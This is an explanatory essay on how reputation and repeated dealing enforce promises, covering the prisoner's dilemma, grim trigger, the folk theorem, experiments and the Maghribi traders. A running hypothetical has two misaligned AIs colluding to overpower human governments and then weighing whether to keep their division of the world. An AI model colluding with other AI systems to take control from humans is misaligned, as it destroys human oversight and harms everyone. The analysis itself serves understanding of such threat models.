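# Reputation and repeated interaction as enforcement, and why they can fail in a final move

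## Promises that no court will enforce

When one person lends another money on a handshake, the borrower can keep it. If the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit, or the borrower lives beyond the reach of the lender's courts, the law offers no remedy. Borrowers often repay anyway, because they expect to need another loan from the same lender or because other lenders will hear of a default. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside enforcer. Repeated dealing and reputation (what others believe about how someone will act, judging by known past conduct) support a good deal of trade in this way. Both depend on the parties having something to gain or lose in the future, and both weaken as those future stakes shrink. The same theory bears on whether several AI systems with different goals would have any reason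 to keep their promises to one another if they seized power from humans together.

The handshake loan is an example of a general problem. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, argues that exchange is always sequential, with some time passing between what one side gives and what the other gives back. Employees work before payday, and investors build before they know whether the government will seize what they have built. Greif reduces the problem to a game with two moves. A lender first decides whether to lend, and if she does not, both parties stay at zero. If she lends, the borrower can repay, which leaves both better off than before, or keep the money, which leaves him better off still and her worse off than if she had never lent. His best move is to keep the money, and she can foresee this, so she does not lend. The borrower loses too, because he would have gained from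 a loan that he repaid, but nothing he says now will bind him later. Describing his business as sound would not persuade her either, since a borrower with a hopeless business would describe it in the same way.

David Hume, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), describes two farmers who each need the other's help to bring in their corn. One farmer's corn is ripe today, and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. They have no affection for each other. Whoever helped first could rely only on the other's gratitude, which neither trusts much, so each works alone and both lose their harvests.

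### The prisoner's dilemma

In the loan, only one side can cheat. Often both sides can, and each must choose without seeing the other's choice. The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row at the Rand Corporation in early 1950. The name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story of a prosecutor who tempts each of two prisoners to confess and testify against the other.

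The encyclopedia also gives a more everyday version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have both caps than either one alone. Each decides whether to give their cap to the other. Both are better off if they swap than if they both keep their caps, but whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his, and the same is true for Rose.

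Players A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. Each cell of the table lists A's points first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do or even know what B wants. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

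This settles the matter in a one-shot game, which the players play only once, so no one can reward or punish their conduct in later dealings. Promising beforehand to cooperate would not help A and B, because the promise doesn't change the numbers in the table and A still gains by breaking it.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If both players are defecting and A alone switches to cooperation, A's payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because A could go from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone in it, since both players get 1 by defecting but would get 3 if both cooperated.

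The points stand for everything a player cares about, and money may be only a part of that. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences background paper for that year's economics prize, notes that if the numbers were sums of money, a perfectly rational player might cooperate out of concern for the other player's income. In a single play of the game, only the order of the four payoffs matters. Their sizes matter when a player has to weigh a gain today against losses later.

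### What can make a promise hold

People do keep promises, so something must either change the payoffs or attach later consequences to the choice. There are six main candidates, and several usually work at once.

- An outside enforcer punishes whoever breaks the agreement, as a court does when it orders a tenant to pay overdue rent.
- Future dealings with the same partner make cheating expensive, which is why a café owner who needs bread tomorrow pays the baker today.
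- Reputation with third parties brings in people whom the cheat never harmed: a plumber does careful work for a customer who is about to emigrate, because the neighbours will ask how the job went.
- An inner motive such as honour makes the breach itself unpleasant, so that a traveller tips the waiter in a town she will never see again.
- Mutual vulnerability leaves each party able to hurt the other, as when two colleagues keep quiet because each knows something embarrassing about the other.
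- Verified commitment is a binding of one's future conduct that the other party can check before relying on it, as when a guest who has promised not to drive home hands over the car keys at the start of the party.

The oldest argument in this field is over how much people can achieve without the outside enforcer. Thomas Hobbes, in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), thought they could achieve very little. He wrote that where no common power stands over the parties, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and greed. In the table, Hobbes's sovereign can be represented as a fine for defecting. A fine of 3 points reduces the 5 to 2 and the 1 to minus 2. Cooperation still earns 3 or 0, so it is now the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 2 points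 would have the same effect.

Guilt that feels as bad as a 3-point fine has the same effect as the fine, because a player who would feel it no longer has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes recognized that pride in keeping one's word could strengthen it, as could fear of the consequences of breaking it, but he thought such pride too rare to count on, especially among people pursuing wealth or command. A partner also cannot see into a player's conscience and has to judge it from conduct.

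Hume was more hopeful about promises made without a sovereign to enforce them. He says a person returns a service because they expect another, and to keep up the exchange of good offices "with me or with others". He describes a promise as a form of words by which the speaker accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if they break it. On this account, people first keep promises out of self-interest, which moral feeling later reinforces. That seems right for village life, but it assumes that other people will find out about a breach and that the promise-breaker will still need their trust, and neither is true everywhere.

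Greif turns these conditions into a list of questions about any private system of enforcement: what happens to someone who breaks an agreement, how the news travels, who applies the penalty, why those people do so even though it may leave them worse off, and why the offender does not just leave. He also warns that an institution that enforces contracts well rarely has to punish anyone, so historians who count punishments may miss the strongest systems. Weak systems can be hard to see too, since people who expect others to cheat make few deals. Greif (2025), in *Commitment, Coercion, and Markets*, still holds that the institutions that enforce contracts determine the range of transactions in which people can commit themselves.

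The American economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory of mutual vulnerability and commitment during the nuclear arms race. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of his view of deterrence, two hostile states can keep the peace if each would suffer retaliation for an attack. This works only if the retaliatory weapons can survive the attack, so a government that wants to prevent war should put its missiles in hardened silos before it builds shelters for its cities. The retaliation must also be likely and harsh enough to outweigh what the attacker stands to gain. A new weapon that could destroy the other side's missiles on the ground would remove the protection, even if neither government had changed its intentions.

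Schelling's example of commitment is a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. He gains by limiting his own options, because the enemy now knows that he cannot retreat. If he had kept a spare bridge, burning the others would have achieved little, and the same is true of any commitment that is easy to reverse. Commitments can also do damage if both sides bind themselves irrevocably to incompatible demands, because neither can then back down. The other side must also be able to see the commitment, which is harder to arrange for a promise about future behaviour than for a bridge.

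### Credible threats and the weight of the future

Most of the supports on the list involve a threat, and a threat is useful only if the other party believes it. A threat is credible if the person making it would still want to carry it out when the time came. Suppose a lender warns that she will spend $5,000 on lawyers to recover a $200 debt. If the borrower believed her, he would repay and she would never have to sue, so each would be responding in the best way to the other's plan. These plans form an equilibrium, which requires only that nobody wants to change plans, but a sensible borrower would ask whether she would really sue. Game theorists now usually impose the stricter requirement, stated in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), that threats to punish uncooperative play must be credible to have any effect.

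Refusing to lend to him again is a much better threat, because it costs her nothing if she expects him to default a second time. Schelling wrote in 1956, in a passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities that the parties value more than the immediate gain. He also saw that people can sometimes create such opportunities by dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that both sides have something to lose at the next step if they cheat.

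How much a player has to lose depends on how much the future counts. Game theorists measure this with the discount factor, d, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. The weight also reflects the chance that there is a next round. If d is 0.9, 3 points in the next round are worth 2.7 points now, and 3 points in the round after that are worth 2.43.

The value of d depends on both a player's patience and the likelihood that the relationship will continue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round affects players in the same way as an interest rate. If a player values next month's points at 95 per cent of today's and sees an 80 per cent chance that the dealings will last until then, d is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. If the chance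 of continuing falls to 5 per cent, d falls below 0.05, however patient the player is. When d is high enough, cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game, in which players play the same game many times and can react to what happened before. The folk theorem extends this to almost any mutually beneficial outcome when the repetition is endless.

### Two AIs and a bargain

A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over humanity's future, and humans could not reverse it. There could be several such systems, with goals that could conflict with one another as well as with ours, though discussions of takeover often picture only one.

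Suppose AI A's goal is to devote as much of the world's energy as possible to proving theorems, and AI B's goal is to cover as much land as possible with forest. They could overpower human governments only by working together, so they agree to take control jointly and divide the world's land and energy equally between them.

The payoff table applies to their position once humans have lost control. Cooperating now means respecting the agreed division, and defecting means trying to seize everything. If both respect the division, they get 3 each. If one attacks while the other keeps its word, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, they get 1 each, because the fight destroys much of what they wanted to divide. The numbers are only illustrative.

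These payoffs assume that fighting (1) is better than giving way (0). In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' example of two countries disputing territory, the ranking of those two outcomes determines which game the countries are playing. If war is the worst outcome, the game is Chicken, in which a country that expects the other to mobilise does better to hold back. If submission is worse than war, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both mobilise. The prisoner's dilemma is the natural model for the two AIs if the loser would be left with nothing it values, for example because its rival deleted it or took all its resources. Chicken would be the right model if war were certain to destroy both of them.

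Before the takeover, AI A and AI B have reason to treat each other well, because each needs the other's help and either could wreck the plan by revealing it to humans. Afterwards, there are no human courts or police to appeal to and no human authority left to warn, so it is unclear what, if anything, would make either of them keep the bargain.

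## How repeated dealing makes cooperation pay

Suppose humans have lost control, and AI A and AI B decide every year whether to respect their division of land and energy or to attack. Each year's payoffs are those in the table, and neither AI knows of any final year. Attacking still has the higher payoff in any single year, so A can do better by cooperating only if its choice this year changes what B does later.

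The simplest strategy that creates such a link is grim trigger: cooperate until either side defects, then defect for ever. If B follows it and A cooperates every year, A gets 3 points a year, discounted by d for each year of waiting:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

If A attacks this year instead, it gets 5 points now. B then defects in every later year, and A's best reply is to defect as well, for 1 point a year:

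5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperation is at least as good as attacking if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If A attacks, it gains 2 points now but loses 2 points in every later year, so cooperating is at least as good only if all the later years together count at least as much as this one. If d is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 points and attacking about 5.7, so A attacks. If d is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and attacking 14, so A cooperates. Waiting before attacking doesn't help A either, because as long as nobody has defected, A faces the same choice with the same future payoffs every year.

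The threat is also credible. Once A has attacked, B expects A to defect forever, so B would get 1 point a year by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B therefore wants to carry out the punishment, unlike the lender who threatened to sue.

All this assumes that every year has the same stakes and that B survives an attack and can still defect. If A's attack destroyed B, A would avoid the long run of 1-point years that would otherwise deter it from cheating.

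### Milder punishments

Under grim trigger, a single attack ends cooperation permanently, which at d = 0.9 is far more punishment than deterrence requires. The two AIs could instead agree to defect for a fixed number of years after any attack and then resume cooperation. The attacker loses 2 points in each year of punishment. One year is never enough, because 2 points lost next year are worth less than 2 points gained now. Two years are enough if d + d² is at least 1, which requires d to be at least about 0.62.

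A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The strategy became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat lets A attack once, cooperate the next year while B retaliates, and return to mutual cooperation the year after. Over the first two years A gets 5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3d, so tit-for-tat deters this only if d is at least two thirds.

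| Response to a defection | Lowest d at which it deters |
|---|---|
| Defect for ever (grim trigger) | 0.50 |
| Both defect for three years | 0.54 |
| Both defect for two years | 0.62 |
| Copy the other's last move (tit-for-tat) | 0.67 |
| Both defect for one year | none |

Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. If A attacks once and both then keep copying each other, they take turns attacking, and B's payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. At d = 0.9 that is worth about 26 points to B, whereas overlooking the attack and cooperating is worth 30. B would do better to overlook it at any d above two thirds, the range in which tit-for-tat was supposed to deter attacks. People still use tit-for-tat, though: in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) find that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat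 account for most of what subjects do.

### The folk theorem

Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain many mutually beneficial outcomes, and mutual cooperation is only one of them. Game theorists passed the theorem around before anyone published it. Whether an outcome is mutually beneficial depends on the benchmark, and much of the theorem's history is about which benchmark to use.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) shows that players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that is better for every player than the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. They do this by threatening to play that equilibrium forever after any deviation. Grim trigger is this threat applied to the prisoner's dilemma.

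The later benchmark, a player's minimax payoff, can be lower. It is the least that the others can hold the player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the table it is 1, because A can still get 1 by defecting if B always defects. Each player also gets 1 in the one-shot equilibrium, so no punishment in that game can be harsher than grim trigger. Other games allow harsher punishments. Two oil producers who each choose how much to pump would both earn some profit in a one-shot equilibrium, but either could flood the market until the price barely covered costs, leaving the other with no profit whatever it did. That threat would deter more than a return to ordinary competition, but carrying it out would also wipe out the punisher's own profit, so it is doubtful that the punisher would go through with it.

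Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed when such threats can be credible. If d is close enough to 1, players can use credible threats to sustain any outcome that they can reach on average by some pattern of play and that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff. This holds if there are only two players or if the game satisfies a condition called full dimensionality, which means roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently.

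The hard part of the proof is giving the punishers a reason to punish. One approach is to threaten them with punishment if they don't, to threaten whoever should punish them, and so on without end. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that this works for players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which it fails when players do discount. In each round of punishment, the offender gets 0 and the punisher gets minus 2, so the punisher must be threatened with a longer punishment than the offender's, and whoever carries out that punishment must be threatened with a still longer one. Because players give little weight to distant rounds, adding more of them eventually adds almost no deterrence.

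With two players, the solution is for each to hold the other to the minimax for a set number of rounds, after which both return to the original arrangement. If either departs from the punishment, the punishment starts over. The offender and the punisher therefore both go through with it, because that is the quickest way back to the original arrangement.

With three or more players this may be impossible, since the moves that hold down one player's payoff can differ from those that hold down another's. Fudenberg and Maskin instead reward the punishers. After the punishment, play moves to an arrangement that gives the punishers slightly more than they would otherwise have received, without giving the offender the same bonus. This requires payoffs that can vary independently. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding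 the offender too. Any two players could hold the third to 0 in a single round, but no credible equilibrium gives the players an average below a quarter of a point, however patient they are.

The theorem covers unfair bargains as well as fair ones. Suppose that in every second year AI A seizes everything while AI B cooperates, and that in the other years both respect the division. A averages about 4 points a year and B about 1.5. If B ever resists, both defect from then on. At d = 0.9, B does better by submitting even at the start of a bad year, when submission is worth about 14 points and resistance 10. Both AIs defecting every year, whatever the other does, is also an equilibrium at any d. Repetition makes the equal division possible for the two AIs, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it over the alternatives.

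### Breaches that are hard to see

A player can punish only a breach that it notices. In the folk theorem as stated above, every player observes all past moves. Economists call it imperfect monitoring when players see only an unreliable sign of what the others did.

The standard example comes from Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984). A few firms agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each can see the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price falls one month, a rival may have overproduced or customers may simply have bought less, and the firms can't tell which from the price alone. If they ignore low prices, each of them can cheat safely. To keep the agreement alive, they have to respond to a low enough price with a period of high output, even when every firm has kept its word and all of them are confident of it. The agreement can survive this way, but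 there will be occasional price wars even if nobody cheats.

Noise is especially bad for grim trigger. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012), described by Dal Bó and Fréchette, each player's choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed before it took effect. Players saw the resulting choices but not the intended ones. Two grim-trigger players would on average reach their first accidental defection in about the fourth round, and would never cooperate again. The subjects mostly avoided this outcome. Many waited for two or three bad rounds before retaliating, or returned to cooperation after a spell of punishment. Such patient or forgiving strategies fitted 74 per cent of the data with noise, compared with 47 per cent without it.

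The effect of noise on cooperation seems to depend on the kind of noise. In one experiment in the survey, cooperation and earnings fell as the signal got worse, but not in two others that used a different kind of signal.

### Punishments that hurt both sides

Grim trigger has another weakness if the players can talk. After an attack, A and B each get 1 point a year forever, though both would prefer 3. A could propose that they forget the attack and start again, and B would gain by accepting. But if A expects B to accept, the threat no longer deters A from attacking.

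Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that a threat can pass the usual test of credibility and still "hurt the innocent as well as the guilty". A threat passes that test if no player acting alone would want to abandon the punishment. Farrell and Maskin also ask whether the players would abandon it together for another continuation of their own agreement that both prefer.

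In the prisoner's dilemma they find a way out by making the cheat do penance. After A attacks, it cooperates for a year while B defects, and then both return to the agreement. B gets 5 points in that year, so it has no reason to waive the penance. At d = 0.9, A gets 29.3 points if it attacks and then does penance, and 30 if it never attacks. Refusing the penance wouldn't help A, because that would only postpone the return to the agreement. If the players are patient enough, one-sided punishments of this kind can support every outcome that the folk theorem allows in the prisoner's dilemma.

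Cooperation is harder to sustain in other games. Farrell and Maskin calculate that, with punishments that survive renegotiation, two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if neither gets much less than a third of it. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors, no cooperation can be sustained.

Whether people bargain their way out of punishments is less clear. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti (2013) ran an experiment on joint projects in which the possibility of renegotiation should have reduced the sustainable effort from high to medium. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the subjects rarely chose medium effort. But those who cooperated used forgiving strategies more often in the games where the theory called for short punishments, so renegotiation may have influenced how they punished.

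### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters can't run a game for ever, but they can let chance decide when it ends. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles played prisoner's dilemmas for money over computer terminals. After each round, one student rolled a four-sided die to decide whether the games would continue. The chance of another round, which served as d, was zero, a half or three quarters. No two students played more than one game together, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that students' conduct couldn't influence their later partners, which ruled out reputation.

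Subjects cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of a further round, 27 per cent when the chance was a half and 38 per cent when it was three quarters. These figures exclude the first three games under each condition, when subjects were still learning. To test whether length alone explained the increase, Dal Bó also ran games with a known number of rounds, equal to the average length of the random-length games. First-round cooperation was 35 per cent in games of exactly four rounds and 46 per cent in random-length games that averaged four rounds.

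He also tested the threshold, using two similar payoff tables. In both, a lone defector got 100 points and a lone cooperator got 10. Under the first table, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. Under the second, these figures were 75 and 45. The formula for grim trigger gives a minimum d of 0.54 for the first table and 0.45 for the second, so when the chance of another round was a half, cooperation was an equilibrium only under the second. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds under the first table and 19 per cent under the second. The difference was large and in the predicted direction, but mutual cooperation was still uncommon under the second table.

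Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. Almost three quarters of these subjects came from studies that one or both of them had co-written, but they report that the main results also hold in other people's data. By the seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where cooperation was an equilibrium and 14 per cent where it was not. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of continuation from about 10 to about 90 per cent adds 13 percentage points to cooperation in the first game, but 61 points by the fifteenth. Lack of experience probably explains why studies from the 1970s and 1980s, whose subjects played only one repeated game under each set of conditions, found so little effect.

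Even so, about half of the experienced subjects defected where cooperation was an equilibrium, probably because the threshold of 0.5 assumes A is certain of B's strategy. Suppose A thinks B will either play grim trigger or always defect. With the payoffs in the table and d at exactly 0.5, A should cooperate only if it is sure B is playing grim trigger. At d = 0.6 an even chance is enough, and at d = 0.9 a chance of about 6 per cent is enough. In the pooled data, the cooperation rate was 56 per cent where cooperating was the better choice for a player who thought the other equally likely to cooperate or defect, and 16 per cent elsewhere. Cooperation reached high levels only where it was worthwhile even for a player with serious doubts about the other.

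The payoff of a lone cooperator, which is 0 in the table, isn't in the formula for the threshold, but it greatly affects how confident a player needs to be in the other to cooperate. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2011) included a game with a three-quarters chance of continuing in which the lone cooperator got minus 15 on the scale of A and B's table. The threshold was still 0.5, so cooperation was an equilibrium. But a player needed to be 80 per cent confident in the other, compared with 20 per cent if the payoff had been 0, and very few subjects cooperated.

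For the two AIs, the lone cooperator keeps its word and is attacked. If it would then lose nearly everything it values, minus 15 may be a better guess for its payoff than 0. Each AI would then have to think the other at least 50% likely to cooperate before cooperating itself, even at d = 0.9.

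## Merchant coalitions and collective punishment

When two people deal with each other every year, the victim of a breach can punish it alone. Many people who have to trust one another with money meet less often, so they may have to rely on multilateral punishment, in which people the cheat did not harm punish him, usually by refusing to deal with him. This needs its own explanation, because those people lost nothing through the breach and may lose a useful partner by punishing it.

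The best-known explanation concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) with pepper to sell in Palermo could sail there himself or ask someone in Palermo to sell it for him. Using an agent saved him the cost and danger of the voyage. But the merchant could not see the price in Palermo, so the agent could report a lower one and pocket the difference, or simply keep the goods. This is the same problem as the handshake loan, because a merchant who expects an agent to cheat will not send the pepper. Yet one trader wrote that "people cannot operate without people", in a letter quoted in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012).

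Almost everything historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded writings in a Fustat synagogue that includes hundreds of business letters. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, inferred from these letters that the traders formed what he called a coalition. Its members hired only one another as agents, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated a member. An agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat himself. Members learned whom to avoid from the news about other traders in their letters.

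### Why an unharmed merchant shuns a cheat

Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) turned this account into a model. There are more agents than merchants, so a merchant can always replace his agent. Each year he offers his agent a wage, and the agent either works honestly or steals. At the end of the year the merchant decides whether to keep him. There is also some chance that the two must part for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as a bankruptcy or a shift in trade routes.

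Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can steal 100 dinars, that he earns nothing when out of work, and that d is 0.9. Each year there is a one-in-five chance that the agent and his merchant are forced to part, and an honest agent looking for work has an even chance of finding it.

If nobody ever hires a cheat again, stealing is worth 100 dinars to an agent, so he will be honest only if his wage this year and his prospects after it are together worth at least that much. If an agent with a clean record is forced to part from his merchant, another will probably hire him soon, so a wage of about 11.6 dinars a year is enough to keep him honest. An agent who has already cheated faces the same risk of parting, but it would end his career. His job is therefore worth less to him at any given wage, and it takes 28 dinars a year to keep him honest.

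A merchant who hires the cheat must pay more than twice the usual wage or expect to lose his goods. He therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, even if he feels no anger at the cheat and no loyalty to the victim. The cheat's wage must be higher only because merchants expect one another to shun him. In the model, all agents are equally inclined to cheat, so a past theft is no sign of bad character, and no one retaliates against a merchant who hires a cheat.

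The opposite expectation can therefore also sustain itself. If merchants believe that only the victim will react, a cheat can find other work as easily as anyone else, so keeping him honest costs no more than keeping anyone else honest, and uninvolved merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif thinks that twelfth-century Genoese traders held this belief and so relied more on courts.

The result depends on the forced partings. Without them, both wages would be 10 dinars, because an agent who never has to look for another job does not care what other merchants think of him. Merchants would then be indifferent between the cheat and an honest agent.

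The same reasoning explains why members preferred to hire other members. An outsider could expect little future work from the group, so he had less to lose by cheating and would have needed a higher wage to stay honest. The reasoning also suggests that merchants made the best agents, since other traders could withhold money they owed to a merchant who cheated. Greif finds that 71 per cent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in his sources worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa.

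Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, points out that this argument explains why other merchants avoid an agent who cheats, but not why the merchant he robbed should dismiss him. If the other merchants cannot see what happened, the victim gains nothing by replacing the thief with a new agent who needs the same wage. If changing agents costs the victim anything, he will keep the thief. Agents can foresee this, so they steal, and the arrangement fails.

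Harbord repairs the model by adding a practice that Greif had reported, in which the traders took a cheat back once he had compensated his victim. In the example, about 88 dinars would be enough. This equals both what the agent gained by stealing 100 instead of earning 11.6 and what his future in the trade is worth to him, so he is just willing to pay. The victim now has a reason to act, because he gets his money back, and the group does not permanently lose a useful agent.

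Compensation is especially valuable when merchants sometimes mistake bad luck for theft. With permanent exclusion, every mistake removes another agent, and in Harbord's version of the model, trade collapses once enough agents have bad reputations. Compensation avoids this but tempts merchants to accuse honest agents. Harbord suggests that the rule allowing agents to cheat a known cheat may have discouraged false accusations, because it exposed merchants accused of dishonesty to losses.

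### Did the coalition exist?

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* that the letters do not show a coalition. The traders registered partnerships in court, had letters certified there and sued over debts. They used Muslim courts as well as Jewish ones, and the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Edwards and Ogilvie also list partnerships with Muslims, which should not have been possible if only the threat of exclusion from the group kept agents honest.

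Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled well enough for collective punishment to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders disputed what they heard and sometimes ignored it. Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo told his partner that he would never have joined him if he had listened to what people said. Many of the passages Greif cites show only that traders valued their reputation with the person they were writing to. Edwards and Ogilvie count five cases that might show punishment by others and reject all five.

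In a letter of 1055, Abun ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem complained that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi elder's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with him. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the letter places the rumours only in Jerusalem, Alexandria and Fustat, names one correspondent who had stopped writing back, and mentions an accusation made in a court. Within four years Abun was doing business with that correspondent again.

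Greif answers that the word they read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered. He also points to a later letter in which Abun says nobody in his region will go into partnership. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom both sides cite, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. On the evidence of the letter, the claim about Sicily seems too strong, but Abun did lose the goodwill of people he had not harmed because of the accusation.

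The case of Yahya ben Musa, an agent in Tunisia, is better evidence. A merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale and complained to the court several times without result. The merchant then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Yahya wrote that people turned hostile and that his debtors conspired not to pay him. His name later appears on a list of charity recipients. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the hostility followed the arrival of a power of attorney in a separate matter and that the debts were owed to his father's estate. Greif thinks the letter and the court appeal concern the same dispute. Even on his reading, the court was involved, though the pressure on Yahya came from other traders.

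In the main collection of 745 documents, Greif finds at most six court papers that might come from disputes between merchants and agents. There are 13 cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, which had to go to court, even though agency relations were much more common than deaths. Goldberg calculates that about three quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders sold goods for each other without pay and with little legal protection. Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, reports that less than 1 per cent of the documents' content deals with legal activity of any kind.

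He says his critics' many references to Muslim partners and agents concern six people, or ten at most, in a sample with at least 550 Maghribis. In Genoa, by comparison, non-Genoese carried or sent at least 18 per cent of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Because outsiders cost more to keep honest, the model predicts few of them, but not zero.

The figures on outsiders are hard to dismiss. Those on lawsuits are less decisive, given Greif's own warning about counting punishments, so he also relies on other signs that the Jewish courts were weak. They awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments and had trouble finding agents who had moved away. One merchant waited about ten years before suing a partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts. Greif's critics can fairly reply that the direct evidence for collective punishment is also weak, since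 it consists of five disputed cases.

The two sides have moved closer than their tone suggests. According to Greif's chronology, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2008 that the legal system was the main means of enforcement, in 2009 that it worked alongside reputation, and in the published article that nobody can tell how important it was. In that article, *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011), they still reject the idea of an exclusive coalition that ostracised cheats, but they accept that traders put pressure on one another through a wider group. Greif says he never denied that traders used courts, which helped define what counted as a breach, publicised breaches and settled claims that a document could prove.

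The letters still support the claim that a trader accused of dishonesty could lose business with people he had not harmed. They do not establish that the whole group acted together, or that reputation could have supported the trade without any courts, but Greif's central point may not depend on either. He notes that news need not reach everyone, as long as a merchant can find out about an agent before hiring him. Bernstein, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, describes the traders as clusters of close associates connected by bridges, and argues that such a network can support reputation under looser conditions than Greif's model requires. On her reading, his central point holds despite the facts the critics raise.

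### Private judges and guild boycotts

Gossip becomes less reliable as a group grows. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* describes how each additional trader raises the cost of monitoring and communication, until state courts are cheaper even with the expense of setting them up. Two economic models show intermediate solutions, in which an organisation strengthens reputation without replacing it.

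Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, consider traders at a large fair who play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time, without knowing the partner's past. A private judge keeps records but has no power to seize anyone's goods. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. If neither does, they trade honestly. If one then cheats, the other can complain to the judge, who orders the cheat to pay damages. If the cheat refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and tells anyone who asks.

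With the payoffs used for A and B, suppose the fee is 0.25 points and the damages are 3. Honest trade earns 2.75 points at each fair. A cheat who pays the damages is left with 5 − 0.25 − 3, or 1.75, so he would have done better to be honest. If he refuses to pay, he saves 3 points, but later partners will defect against him and he will earn 1 point at each fair instead of 2.75. At d = 0.9 he would lose nearly 16 points this way, so he pays the damages even though nobody can force him to.

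Paying the judge's fee for information seems unnecessary if everyone is honest, but if no one asks for the information, cheats have nothing to fear. The judge therefore hears complaints only from traders who asked about their partner beforehand, so a partner can safely cheat anyone who skips the fee. The judge could also take bribes, but in the model the prospect of losing future income restrains him. Online ratings now pass on similar information among strangers.

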